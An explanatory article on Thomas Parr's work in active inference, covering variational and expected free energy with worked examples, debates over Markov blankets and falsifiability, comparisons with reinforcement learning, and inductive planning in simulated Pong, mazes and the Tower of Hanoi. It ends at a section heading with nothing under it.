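# Thomas Parr on active inference as a theory of agency and AI

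## Thomas Parr, the textbook and the idea of free energy

Thomas Parr is a neurologist and theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Oxford and the lead author of the first textbook on active inference, a theory of how brains, and possibly machines, perceive, act and plan. According to the theory, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an agent's model predicts and what the agent senses. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London (UCL), developed the theory from his free energy principle, the claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

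Parr studied medicine at UCL and took a PhD there with Friston, much of it on how action contributes to seeing. According to OUCAGS (2025), Oxford's graduate school for clinical academics, he modelled the quick eye movements people use to sample a scene and how these may go wrong in visual neglect, a syndrome in which patients fail to attend to one side of space. He then used brain imaging and eye tracking to test the models' hypotheses about brain connectivity. In June 2025 he was an Academic Clinical Fellow at Oxford, studying cognitive disorders in neurodegenerative disease and the loss of rhythm in the repetitive movements of people with Parkinson's disease.

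The textbook is *Active Inference* (2022), which Parr wrote with Friston and with Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council in Rome. Half of it explains the theory and the other half explains how to build models with it. Friston writes in a note at the front, "I did not write much of this book." Parr and Pezzulo therefore wrote most of the text, though the theory is mostly Friston's.

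### Generative models, surprise and free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states produce what an agent senses. Hidden states are features of the world that the agent cannot observe directly and has to infer. The model consists of a prior, p(x), which is the probability of each hidden state x before any observation, and a likelihood, p(y | x), which is the probability of an observation y given that state.

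Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln p(y). An observation certain to occur has a surprise of zero, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The word does not refer to a feeling. In *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) give the example of a fish, for which being out of water is a surprising state. A fish that often got into such states would not live long.

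An agent usually cannot compute its surprise. To find p(y) it would have to add up the probability of the observation under every possible combination of hidden states, and thirty yes-or-no features already give more than a billion combinations. Variational free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute. It depends on the current observation and on the agent's current belief about the hidden states, a probability distribution q(x), and one can write it in two equivalent ways:

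F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y)  (divergence minus log evidence)

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x)] − E_q[ln p(y | x)]  (complexity minus accuracy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. "Evidence" is the statistical term for p(y). Written as divergence minus log evidence, free energy is an upper bound on surprise, because it equals the surprise plus the divergence between the agent's belief and the correct posterior, p(x | y), the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The agent can't calculate free energy in that form, because it lacks the quantities involved. It can calculate complexity minus accuracy, which contains only the prior, the likelihood and the current belief. Complexity is how far the agent's belief has moved from its prior, and accuracy is how well, on average, that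 belief accounts for the observation.

Take an agent in a room that may or may not be hot. Its prior for "hot" is 0.2. If the room is hot, the agent feels warm with probability 0.9, and if the room is not hot, with probability 0.1. The agent now feels warm. The total probability of that sensation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so its surprise is 1.35 nats, and Bayes' rule puts the new probability of "hot" at 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. Here is the free energy of three beliefs the agent might hold after feeling warm:

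| Belief in "hot" | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior, unchanged) | 0.000 | 1.863 | 1.863 |
| 0.69 (the correct posterior) | 0.566 | 0.781 | 1.347 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 1.609 | 0.105 | 1.715 |

The agent lowers its free energy from 1.86 to 1.35 by moving its belief from 0.2 to 0.69. Certainty would fit the sensation better, but the added complexity would outweigh the improvement in fit. Free energy is lowest exactly at the Bayesian answer, where it equals surprise.

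Perception can only close the gap between free energy and surprise, so it cannot take free energy below 1.35 nats, the surprise of the warmth the agent has already felt. The agent can lower the surprise itself by acting, for example by opening a window to change what it feels next. Under the same prior, "not warm" has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30 nats.

The window calculation depends on the prior for "hot" staying at 0.2. If the agent took its updated belief of 0.69 as the new prior, then "warm" would have a surprise of 0.42 and "not warm" a surprise of 1.06, so the agent would do better to leave the window shut. For action to correct the temperature, some prior has to stay fixed despite the evidence, as a lasting expectation about the kind of room the agent lives in. The book's opening chapter accordingly describes surprise as the difference between the sensations an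 agent has and those it prefers. Goals therefore enter the theory as prior preferences, and to choose among future courses of action the agent needs a further quantity, expected free energy.

### The low road and the high road

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston offer two routes to the theory. One, which they call the low road, starts from the brain. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference from sensations to their causes, and the modern "Bayesian brain" hypothesis is a mathematical version of this idea. The brain cannot do exact inference, for the reason given above, so it must approximate, and minimising free energy is one way to do so.

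The low road also leads to a proposal about neurons called predictive coding, in which higher levels of the cortex send predictions down and lower levels send prediction errors back up. Each error counts in proportion to its precision, the inverse of its variance, so a reliable signal changes beliefs more than a noisy one. To explain movement, the theory needs to add only reflexes. The brain predicts the sensations that a moving arm would produce, and reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

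Free energy was used in statistics before it became the basis of a theory of the brain. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial for a journal issue that marked Friston's 65th birthday, traces this history. It starts with the general linear model, which researchers use to estimate how much an experimental condition contributes to the signal at each point of a brain scan. The second formula is dynamic causal modelling, in which researchers write down a generative model of how populations of neurons drive one another, then use free energy to estimate the connections and compare rival wiring diagrams. A related method, generalised filtering, tracks hidden states as they change, and under simplifying assumptions its equations become those of predictive coding. Parr and his co-authors remark that a method for analysing data has then become a hypothesis about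 how brains perceive. The last two formulae are the free energy principle and expected free energy.

The high road starts with a question far removed from neurons. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), with Parr as the last of seven authors, reverse the usual question of what things must do in order to exist and ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" Their argument runs roughly as follows.

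- The states of any system change through a regular flow plus random fluctuations: dx/dt = f(x) + ω.
- If the system persists for some time, the probability distribution over its states, p(x), stays the same over that time even though the states keep changing. The system keeps coming back to a characteristic set of states, as a healthy human body keeps coming back to about 37 °C.
- Random fluctuations would scatter the system away from that set. The flow must therefore include a part that runs downhill on surprise, −ln p(x), towards more probable states. Another part circulates among equally probable states and leaves surprise as it was.
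- To speak of a "thing" at all, one must separate its states from everything else. The authors do this with a Markov blanket.

A Markov blanket is the set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. An observer who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. Formally, p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b), where μ stands for internal states, η for external states and b for the blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Parr and colleagues write that, given this partition, one can interpret the internal states as encoding a belief about the external ones, and the changes in internal and active states as reducing free energy.

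The words "can interpret" matter because, on the high road, free energy minimisation is a description that fits whatever persists behind a blanket. Friston's preface to the textbook extends it to "all creatures and particles". On the low road, it is a mechanism that brains may or may not use. The book reasonably treats the two as complementary, but support for one is not support for the other. Finding that the brain does not do predictive coding would not refute the high road, and a flawless derivation from physics would not show what the cortex does.

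### Is a Markov blanket a real boundary?

The Markov blanket has drawn more criticism than any other part of the high road. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) trace the concept to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 1988 as an aid to reasoning about networks of variables. In their example, adapted from a textbook, a burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Anyone who knows those four can ignore the rest of the network when estimating whether something moved, but the four do not physically surround the movement as a membrane surrounds a cell.

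Yet writers on the free energy principle have used blankets to decide where an organism, or even a mind, ends. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this mistakes a statistical tool for a feature of the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are part of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of systems. Moving from the first to the second requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. *Five Fristonian Formulae* helps explain why people make this move, since its history shows that many methods in the free energy literature began as analysts' tools and were later treated as something the organism itself does.

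Parr was the sole author of "What's special about space?", one of thirty-five commentaries published with the article. He welcomed the effort to remove ambiguity but denied that there are two kinds of blanket. Conditional independence is a property of a probability distribution, and Parr treats a model as a joint probability distribution. So every blanket is relative to a model, and only the model differs from case to case.

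Parr illustrates a Markov blanket with three beads on a line, connected by springs. The left and right beads affect each other only through the middle one, so the middle bead's position is a Markov blanket between them. In this system the blanket is also a boundary in space, which Parr attributes to three conditions. The positions must vary together in a structured way, which any non-trivial blanket ensures. The beads on either side must be very unlikely to come right up against the blanket, which the compressed springs ensure here. The model must also describe a system that changes over time while its overall distribution stays constant.

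This reply is a substantial concession, because if a blanket needs such conditions before anyone can read it as a spatial boundary, finding a blanket does not by itself locate the edge of anything. In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues cited Parr in support of this caution, arguing that a structure in a model shows a real boundary only if the mapping from model to world preserves structure. They gave "a resounding no" to the question of whether the two blankets are really one, because a Friston blanket comes with extra assumptions about which parts of a system influence which.

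Part of the dispute is about labels, since both sides accept that extra assumptions are necessary but disagree about whether they belong to the "model" or the "blanket". A technical exchange from the year before is more informative on the more serious question of whether living things satisfy those assumptions. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that definitions of the blanket in different papers were not equivalent, and proved by counterexample that a central lemma in the original argument was false as stated. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021), the published reply on Markov blankets that Parr co-signed, answers this critique rather than Bruineberg's. It treats the target of the critique as an early formulation and, in a passage that Bruineberg and colleagues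 quote, restricts the principle to blankets that arise from "sparse flows", in which the internal and active states have no direct coupling to external states. This restriction saves the principle from the counterexample but leaves open whether it applies to any particular system.

Organisms are a difficult case because, as Nave, another of the commentators, points out, a cell constantly replaces the material of its own membrane, which makes it more like a candle flame than a pendulum. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) largely accepts the difficulty, which it traces to an earlier focus on static blankets; the proposed counterexamples, such as flames and organisms, have boundaries that wander. A blanket that moves with the system may well deal with turnover, but it does less to answer an objection by Raja, Baggs, Chemero and Anderson, who note that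 the modeller has to decide what the states are before looking for a blanket among them. For an animal approaching a gap between two obstacles, the relevant external state might be the position of each obstacle or the width of the gap, and the formalism does not determine which. Someone who wants to say where an agent begins and ends therefore still has to defend a particular model of the agent.

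### Can anything count against the theory?

Another common complaint is that no observation could refute the free energy principle. Parr and his co-authors mostly agree. Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and say that, as a mathematical statement, it is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to compute a ball's path once the particulars are specified, but not to learn how to throw the ball. For the free energy principle, the particulars are the generative model. Choosing a specific model means committing to a specific theory, which evidence can refute. Whether a given class of systems fits the principle's definitions is, they add, also an empirical question.

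Pezzulo and colleagues defend active inference in the same way, but more bluntly. They call it a category error to ask for evidence for or against the framework, because "A framework is not in itself a hypothesis." Researchers use the framework to state hypotheses as generative models, derive the behaviour each model would produce, and compare the models using measured data.

The defence is reasonable, but it means that a model's success supports that model and gives very little support to the principle. And if nothing could contradict the textbook's claim that all behaviour and cognition in living organisms follow a single imperative, the claim is a decision about how to model organisms rather than a discovery about them.

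There is also a practical worry that, with enough freedom over priors, a modeller can explain many behaviours as free energy minimisation after the fact. If a person sits in the hot room with the window shut, the modeller can give that person a prior of 0.8 for "hot". "Feels warm" then has a surprise of only 0.30, and the shut window fits the theory. A meaningful test therefore requires the researcher to fix the model beforehand or compare it with a rival on the same data.

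Pezzulo and colleagues describe a model of this testable kind, which Parr and Friston published in 2019. The task is a standard test of working memory in which a target flashes at the edge of a screen and, after a delay, the subject must look at where it was. The model's hidden states are the direction of gaze, the location of the target and the current stage of the task, and it uses these to predict how eye movements should vary with the length of the delay. The account of movement given above can also be tested. Mainstream theories hold that the brain sends commands to the muscles, whereas active inference holds that it sends predictions, which reflexes fulfil. Pezzulo and colleagues include such claims about the motor system among those that future experiments should examine more closely.

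## How an agent chooses what to do

Variational free energy scores an agent's beliefs against an observation the agent already has. To choose between policies, or possible courses of action, the agent must compare observations it hasn't made yet. It does this with expected free energy, G, which is lower, and so better, the more closely a policy's likely outcomes match the agent's preferences and the more the agent would learn by following the policy.

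### One decision cycle

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, describe the standard scheme, in which time moves in discrete steps. At each step the agent goes through the same cycle:

1. It infers the current hidden state from its latest observation by minimising variational free energy.
2. For each policy, it predicts the hidden states that would follow and the observations they would produce.
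3. It computes G for each policy, adding up the scores of all future steps.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)), which gives a policy with a lower score a higher probability.
5. It takes the next action, choosing according to those probabilities.
6. It makes a new observation and updates its beliefs about the hidden state and about which policy to follow.

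Two equivalent formulas give the score of a single future step. In both, q(y | π) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe under policy π, and p(y | C) is its prior preference over observations.

G(π) = D[q(y | π) ‖ p(y | C)] + E_q[H(p(y | x))]  (risk plus ambiguity)

G(π) = −E_q[D[q(x | y, π) ‖ q(x | π)]] − E_q[ln p(y | C)]  (minus information gain, minus expected log preference)

Risk is how far the predicted observations diverge from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the entropy, H, that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the hidden state. A dim room is ambiguous because the same object can look like several things. Information gain is how far the agent expects a new observation to shift its belief about the hidden state. The formulas give the same result if the agent updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

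Suppose a switch is either up or down, and the agent considers the two equally likely. In a lit place, the agent can see the switch's real position. In a dark place, the switch looks up or down at random, whatever its real position. The agent prefers dark places (0.6) to lit ones (0.4) and does not care which way the switch points.

| | Lit place | Dark place |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (nats) | 0.693 | 0 |
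| Minus expected log preference | 0.916 | 0.511 |
| G | 0.223 | 0.511 |
| Probability of going there | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| G once the agent knows the switch's position | 0.916 | 0.511 |
| Probability of going there then | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The agent is more likely to go to the light, although it prefers the dark. Once it has seen the switch, it has nothing left to learn, so it chooses by its preferences alone and goes to the dark with probability 0.6. The gain of 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so an agent that preferred the dark more than twice as strongly as the light would favour the dark from the start.

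Adding risk and ambiguity to score each place leads to the same choice. The lit place has a risk of 0.92 and no ambiguity, while the dark place has a risk of 0.51 and an ambiguity of 0.69. The totals, 0.92 and 1.20, are both 0.69 higher than the values of G in the table because this calculation also includes the agent's even preference over the two readings of the switch. The softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so the probabilities stay the same.

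Many versions of the scheme multiply G by a precision, γ, which sets how confident the agent is in its evaluation of policies. The table uses γ = 1. With γ = 10 the agent would go to the light with probability 0.95, and with γ near zero it would choose at random.

### Eye movements and symptoms

Parr has applied this scheme mainly to eye movements. *The computational pharmacology of oculomotion* (Parr and Friston, 2019) simulates a working-memory task in which a central cross turns from red to blue to show when the subject may look at the remembered target. Every 250 milliseconds the simulated subject chooses among five places to look, and it prefers the feedback "correct" to "incorrect". Muscles work with continuous lengths and forces, so this choice alone cannot move an eye. *The Discrete and Continuous Brain* (Parr and Friston, 2018) therefore connects the planner to a continuous model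 of the eye. Each place corresponds to a point in space, and the continuous model predicts that the eye will settle at the average of these points, weighted by their probabilities. Reflexes then pull the eye towards that position, and evidence about where the eye went passes back to the planner. Parr and Friston suggest that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure with inputs from both the cortex and the basal ganglia, connects the two levels.

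The pharmacology paper links dopamine to the precision of beliefs about policies, acetylcholine to the precision with which hidden states predict sensations, and noradrenaline to the precision of beliefs about how states change. With less simulated dopamine, the eyes move to the wrong places at the wrong times, much as people with Parkinson's disease have trouble looking at remembered locations. With less acetylcholine, the movements become slower and shorter, as they do after a dose of hyoscine, a motion sickness drug that blocks acetylcholine. So far, the only evidence is that the simulations resemble published findings. Parr and Friston did not fit the model to patients, and it failed to reproduce the effect of dopamine-related drugs on the speed of eye movements. They propose testing the prediction that blocking noradrenaline should make performance more sensitive to a loss of dopamine.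 Parr has also simulated damage in other papers. In *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* (2017), Parr and Friston damaged a model in three ways that each reproduced the poor visual search of neglect, so one symptom may have several computational causes. In *Active inference and the anatomy of oculomotion* (2018), they cut simulated brainstem pathways and obtained the eye movements of patients with damage to the same tracts. In *The computational neurology of movement under active inference* (2021), Parr, Limanowski and colleagues simulated a clinical examination of the arm in which tendon reflexes emerged from the model.

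### Comparison with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the usual approach to training agents by trial and error, an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. In active inference, a reward is another observation, which the agent may or may not prefer. A modeller can convert rewards into preferences by making the preference for an outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward, but the two kinds of agent still have different aims. A reward maximiser that knew the position of the switch would always go to the dark, whereas the active inference agent goes there 60% of the time, in proportion to its preference.

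Noor Sajid, Philip Ball, Parr and Friston compared the two approaches in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019). They used a three-by-three version of FrozenLake, a simple test environment from OpenAI. The agent has to reach a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The Frisbee and the hole occupy two known squares, but which one is in which square can vary. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves, and reaching the Frisbee scores 100. The Frisbee stayed in place for all 500 episodes in one condition and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

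Two of the agents used Q-learning, which learns from experience how valuable each action is in each square. One explored at random 10% of the time, and the other began by exploring all the time and gradually stopped. A Bayesian reinforcement learner kept probability distributions over how moves work and where the reward is. The remaining two used active inference, one with preferences and one without. These are the average scores over 200 runs:

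| Agent | Frisbee stays | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random exploration | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, declining exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

After a swap, the active inference agent recovered within one episode, while the reinforcement learners needed about 40 episodes after the first swap. This is weak evidence that expected free energy is a better objective than reward, because the active inference agent's model already included both layouts as possible hidden states. It only had to infer that the layout had changed, whereas the Bayesian learner needed enough new evidence to outweigh everything it had accumulated for the old layout. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might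 do as well. In another experiment, where the Frisbee stayed in place and the rewards matched the preferences, the Bayesian and active inference agents scored within half a point of each other whenever the Frisbee carried a reward.

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from what they observed. Some fell into the hole, repeatedly observed themselves there, and came to prefer it. When an agent was also learning how the environment worked, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count such an agent as successful because it maintains a consistent pattern of behaviour. A designer who wanted it to reach the Frisbee would call it a failure, but there is no basis for that judgement in the learning rule.

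### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid, Parr and colleagues prove when the two approaches coincide. They assume that the agent plans for a finite number of steps, knows how its actions change the world and which states carry reward, and infers hidden states exactly. They also set the agent's preference for a state with reward R proportional to exp(βR) and let β grow without limit, so that all the probability concentrates on the states with the highest reward.

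Under these conditions, any sequence of actions that minimises G also maximises expected reward. Any difference in expected reward now outweighs the agent's other concerns, including the kind of curiosity that sent it to the lit place. Those concerns only affect its choice among equally rewarding sequences, where it picks those that keep its options open and lead to unambiguous observations.

The standard scheme guarantees the best action only when the agent plans a single step ahead. It scores each possible first action by adding up the weights of all the sequences that begin with it, including sequences the agent would abandon once it saw the outcome. An agent following a fixed sequence also cannot adjust to what it learns on the way. In a maze where a sign shows which of two arms holds a reward, the sequence "read the sign, then turn left" leads to the correct arm only half the time.

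Sophisticated inference, which Friston, Da Costa, Parr and two others published in 2021, deals with this by giving the agent beliefs about its own future beliefs. The agent considers each observation it might make, what it would then believe and what it would then do, so it can evaluate the plan "read the sign, then turn the way it points". It scores an action by adding the action's immediate G to the G it expects from the best actions it could take afterwards, working from the last step back to the first. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this is the same as backward induction, a standard method for finding optimal plans, and so gives the best action over any finite number of steps. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the published scheme usually infers hidden states only approximately, and the number of possible futures soon becomes too large to search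 in full.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add an exploration bonus by hand. Advocates of active inference count it as an advantage that expected free energy (G) already contains an information-seeking term. That advantage depends on whether G itself follows from the free energy principle.

Parr and Friston repeat the usual argument, a reductio ad absurdum. If a creature that minimises free energy did not expect to choose policies that minimise expected free energy, it would infer and follow policies that do not minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption that it does. This may show that the creature has to minimise some kind of free energy in the future, but not which kind. Sajid and colleagues, including Parr, concede that "this does not tell us how to construct an expected free energy functional".

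Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derive what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy, which they call the free energy of the future. They require it to have the same form and also to be an upper bound on surprise. It differs from G in one term, where it uses the agent's belief after an observation and G uses the belief before it. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so minimizing G rewards learning. G is also not an upper bound on surprise. For the lit place, G is 0.22, while the expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences is 0.92.

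An agent that used the free energy of the future would score the lit place at 0.92 and the dark at 0.51, and would favour the dark from the start. Millidge and colleagues say that such an agent actively avoids information. That is too strong for this example, where the agent's beliefs are exact, so a gain in accuracy cancels the penalty for learning and the agent is indifferent to information. Their main point still holds, because the agent has no drive to seek information.

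They propose to start instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This quantity has the same information-gain term as G, so they conclude that it produces the same exploration. Sajid and colleagues reply in a footnote that the proposal subtracts ambiguity from G and yields agents that do not seek information. Both can be right in the example, depending on what the agent sees in the dark. If the switch looks up or down at random there, the agent favours the dark, because only risk remains once ambiguity is removed. But if the dark always looked equally blank, neither place would be ambiguous, and the agent would go to the light with probability 0.57, as before. The proposed agent is therefore curious, but it does not avoid noise. Sajid and colleagues do not derive the ambiguity term. They keep it because they want to model curious agents, which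 is a sensible reason.

Parr and Friston offered a different foundation a year before this criticism. Their generalised free energy treats future observations as hidden states. Perception and planning then minimise the same quantity, and the agent no longer needs a separate prior belief that it will minimise G. This quantity equals complexity plus risk plus ambiguity for a future step, and reduces to variational free energy once the agent has made the observation.

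Parr and Friston simulated both versions in a T-shaped maze with a cue that reveals which arm is likely to hold a reward. Both agents visited the cue first and then went to the reward. Before setting off, however, the standard agent expected to stay by the cue, while the generalised agent expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. Parr and Friston describe this as an optimistic distortion of beliefs about the future. The distortion leads the agent to act, because the agent tries to fulfil those beliefs.

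Generalised free energy makes the reductio unnecessary, but it does not explain where curiosity comes from. Its definition averages over a joint belief about states and observations, yet it measures the entropy of each separately. Parr and Friston acknowledge that the information-seeking term depends on this difference. The term disappears if the definition uses the entropy of the joint belief, as an ordinary variational free energy would. They also describe generalised free energy as an upper bound on expected surprise, but the bound fails whenever information gain exceeds complexity, as it does in the lit place.

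*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), a more recent assessment, leaves the question partly open. It examines whether the four formulas for G found in the literature can be derived from a single root definition. In one setting all four can, but nobody has justified the root definition, and the agent can prefer only observations that some mixture of hidden states could produce. For example, an agent that feels warm only 90% of the time even in a hot room could not prefer to feel warm 99% of the time. In the other setting a justification exists, but it covers only two of the formulas, excluding the one that separates information gain from preference. The version later published in *Neural Computation* keeps this conclusion.

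For now, the best support for G is the behaviour it predicts. Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments in which people explore deliberately and keep their options open, even when the task is to collect rewards. These findings count against models that only maximise immediate reward, but reinforcement learning with an added bonus for information could also explain them.

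## From reacting to pursuing a goal

The agents described so far pursue goals by preferring some observations to others. In 2023 Parr joined Friston and eleven other researchers in proposing another kind of goal, a particular hidden state that the agent intends to reach. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, use it to distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

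| Behaviour | How the agent chooses | Probability of action u | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds to its current state without predicting what will follow | (fixed response) | Thermostats |
| "Sentient" | It predicts what each action would lead it to observe | softmax(−G) | Insects, perhaps |
| Intentional | It also avoids actions that lead away from an intended hidden state | softmax(−G − H) | Mammals, perhaps |

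G is expected free energy, as before, and H is a penalty for leaving the path to the intended state. The animals are only illustrations, since the models were not fitted to any animal's behaviour.

Friston and colleagues define "sentient" in terms that a generative model can express, without claiming that a sentient agent feels anything. They leave open whether the same approach could explain subjective experience. "Intentional" also has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The agent in the T-shaped maze counts as merely sentient, because its goal is an observation. Friston and colleagues note that a baby could not act intentionally by this definition, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states.

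Parr has also drawn the line between reacting and pursuing a goal in a different place. In a review published a few weeks after the preprint, Pezzulo and colleagues, including Parr, contrast a reactive brain, which chooses actions from past reinforcement and the current cue, with a predictive brain, which imagines a preferred future and acts to bring it about. They call the predictive brain's behaviour goal-directed without requiring an intended hidden state.

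### Neurons that play Pong

The 2023 paper grew out of an experiment on living neurons. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in two other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the cells received a regular 100 Hz burst of stimulation for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz, and the ball set off again in a random direction. If neurons minimise free energy, they should come to avoid misses, because misses make their input unpredictable.

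The cultures' rallies were longer in minutes 6 to 20 of a session than in the first five minutes. The control groups, which included chips without cells and cultures that received no information about the ball, did not improve. Neither did cultures that could sense the ball but received no feedback when they missed it. What the cultures learned did not clearly last from one session to the next.

It is less certain that predictability taught them. The two kinds of feedback also differed in frequency and duration, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that high firing rates can strengthen connections between neurons. A 100 Hz burst after each hit might simply have strengthened whatever activity had produced the hit, which would be close to ordinary reinforcement. Cultures that received silence in place of both kinds of feedback still did better than cultures without feedback, which counts somewhat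 against this explanation, but they did not improve significantly during a session. Kagan and colleagues also used the entropy of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation, but it rose even more after silence. They describe their findings as supportive but not conclusive.

Friston and colleagues then simulated a culture with an active inference agent. Its world was a box of 5 × 6 pixels with a paddle one pixel wide. The agent started with no information about how hidden states related to the pixels, or about its ability to control the paddle. A miss filled the pixels with random input. The agent kept missing for the first 150 time steps, then played rallies of up to seven hits within about two minutes of simulated time.

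Without any reward for hitting the ball, the agent learned that certain hidden states led to unpredictable observations. Because ambiguity raises G, it moved the paddle to avoid those states, but it could do so only when they were imminent. In a box eight pixels wide and four high, where the paddle had to start moving sooner, its rallies reached four hits at most.

Friston and colleagues suggest that the living cultures were sentient but not intentional, since they never played fluently. The simulation shows that avoiding ambiguity is enough to produce short rallies. But showing that the cells were planning would require comparing the planning model with a reactive model on the same recordings, which the paper doesn't do.

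### Working backwards from a goal

To play the harder game, an agent has to prepare for events several moves away. Inductive planning avoids searching every possible future by starting at the end:

1. Fix the intended hidden state.
2. Find every state from which the agent could get there in one move, and add it to the set.
3. Find every state from which the agent could reach any state in the set, add those too, and repeat until the set includes the agent's current state.
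4. Go back to the set as it was one round earlier. It contains the states from which the agent can still arrive in the remaining number of moves.
5. Add the penalty H to actions that would probably lead outside that earlier set, and choose an action using softmax(−G − H).
6. Make the move, then repeat the calculation from the new state.

Suppose a building has a hall with a storeroom on one side and a corridor on the other. The corridor leads to the stairs, and the stairs lead to the roof. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to an adjoining place. It is in the hall and intends to reach the roof.

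Working backwards, the agent begins with the roof and adds the stairs, then the corridor, then the hall. The roof is therefore three moves away. The set one round earlier contained the roof, the stairs and the corridor, so the agent should go to the corridor. Suppose also that the agent has never seen inside the storeroom, which makes it attractive to a curious agent, and that the penalty is 6.9, the negative logarithm of 0.001:

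| | Storeroom | Corridor | Stay in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability without an intended state | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| H | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Probability with an intended state | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.001 |

The storeroom incurs the penalty because entering it means the agent could no longer reach the roof in three moves. It is not strictly a dead end, since the agent could walk back out. Curiosity and preferences still affect the choice, but mainly among actions that keep to a shortest route.

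The method is fast because it records only whether a move is possible. Any move whose probability exceeds a small threshold counts as possible, so the backward search treats unlikely and nearly certain moves alike. Friston and colleagues therefore restrict inductive planning to agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of what their actions do.

In the harder game of Pong, the intended states were hits. After about a minute the agent had rallies of four to six hits, and after about three minutes it played fluently. The results for the agent without intended states cover only the first two minutes, so the two agents can be compared only over that period. Rallies had at most four hits without intended states and up to six with them.

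### A maze and a puzzle

The maze experiment combined an intended state with preferences about the route. The agent could sense only whether its current square was white or black, and it preferred to avoid black squares, as if they gave a shock. It explored for 256 steps, without returning to any square until it had visited them all. Friston and colleagues then gave it a target location. When the agent favoured white over black by odds of about 3 to 1, it crossed a black square to take a shortcut to the target. At about 55 to 1, the planner treated moves onto black squares as impossible, and the agent took a route of about 20 steps that avoided them.

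For the Tower of Hanoi, Friston and colleagues used four coloured balls on three towers, which allow 360 arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves for each problem. One agent only preferred observations that matched the target, so it tried to make the balls look more like the target with every move. It solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer. The other agent had the target arrangement as its intended state and solved all 100 problems, some of which needed eight moves or more.

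Both agents evaluated G only one step ahead, but the successful agent also had a backward search that could cover 64 moves. The result therefore shows how little computation an agent needs to make long plans in a small, known world. It does not show whether inductive planning is better than other methods that search as deeply, since any of them would easily solve a puzzle with 360 arrangements.

The modellers also supplied much of what the agents needed, including the intended states, the available actions and the number of hidden states. In the easier game of Pong, they gave the agent a model in which 40 hidden states follow one another in a fixed loop. A ball moving diagonally in a 5 × 6 box returns to its starting position and direction after exactly 40 steps, so the model included the length of the ball's cycle before the agent had observed any play.

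Friston and colleagues note that agents can learn intended states, but leave this for later work. *From pixels to planning* (2024), which reuses the method, specifies intended states as events that bring a reward. The modellers also chose the hidden states in these simulations. They included only what was relevant, so the agents did not have to work that out. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference has not explained how an agent works out what is relevant to its situation.

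### Could reinforcement learning explain the same behaviour?

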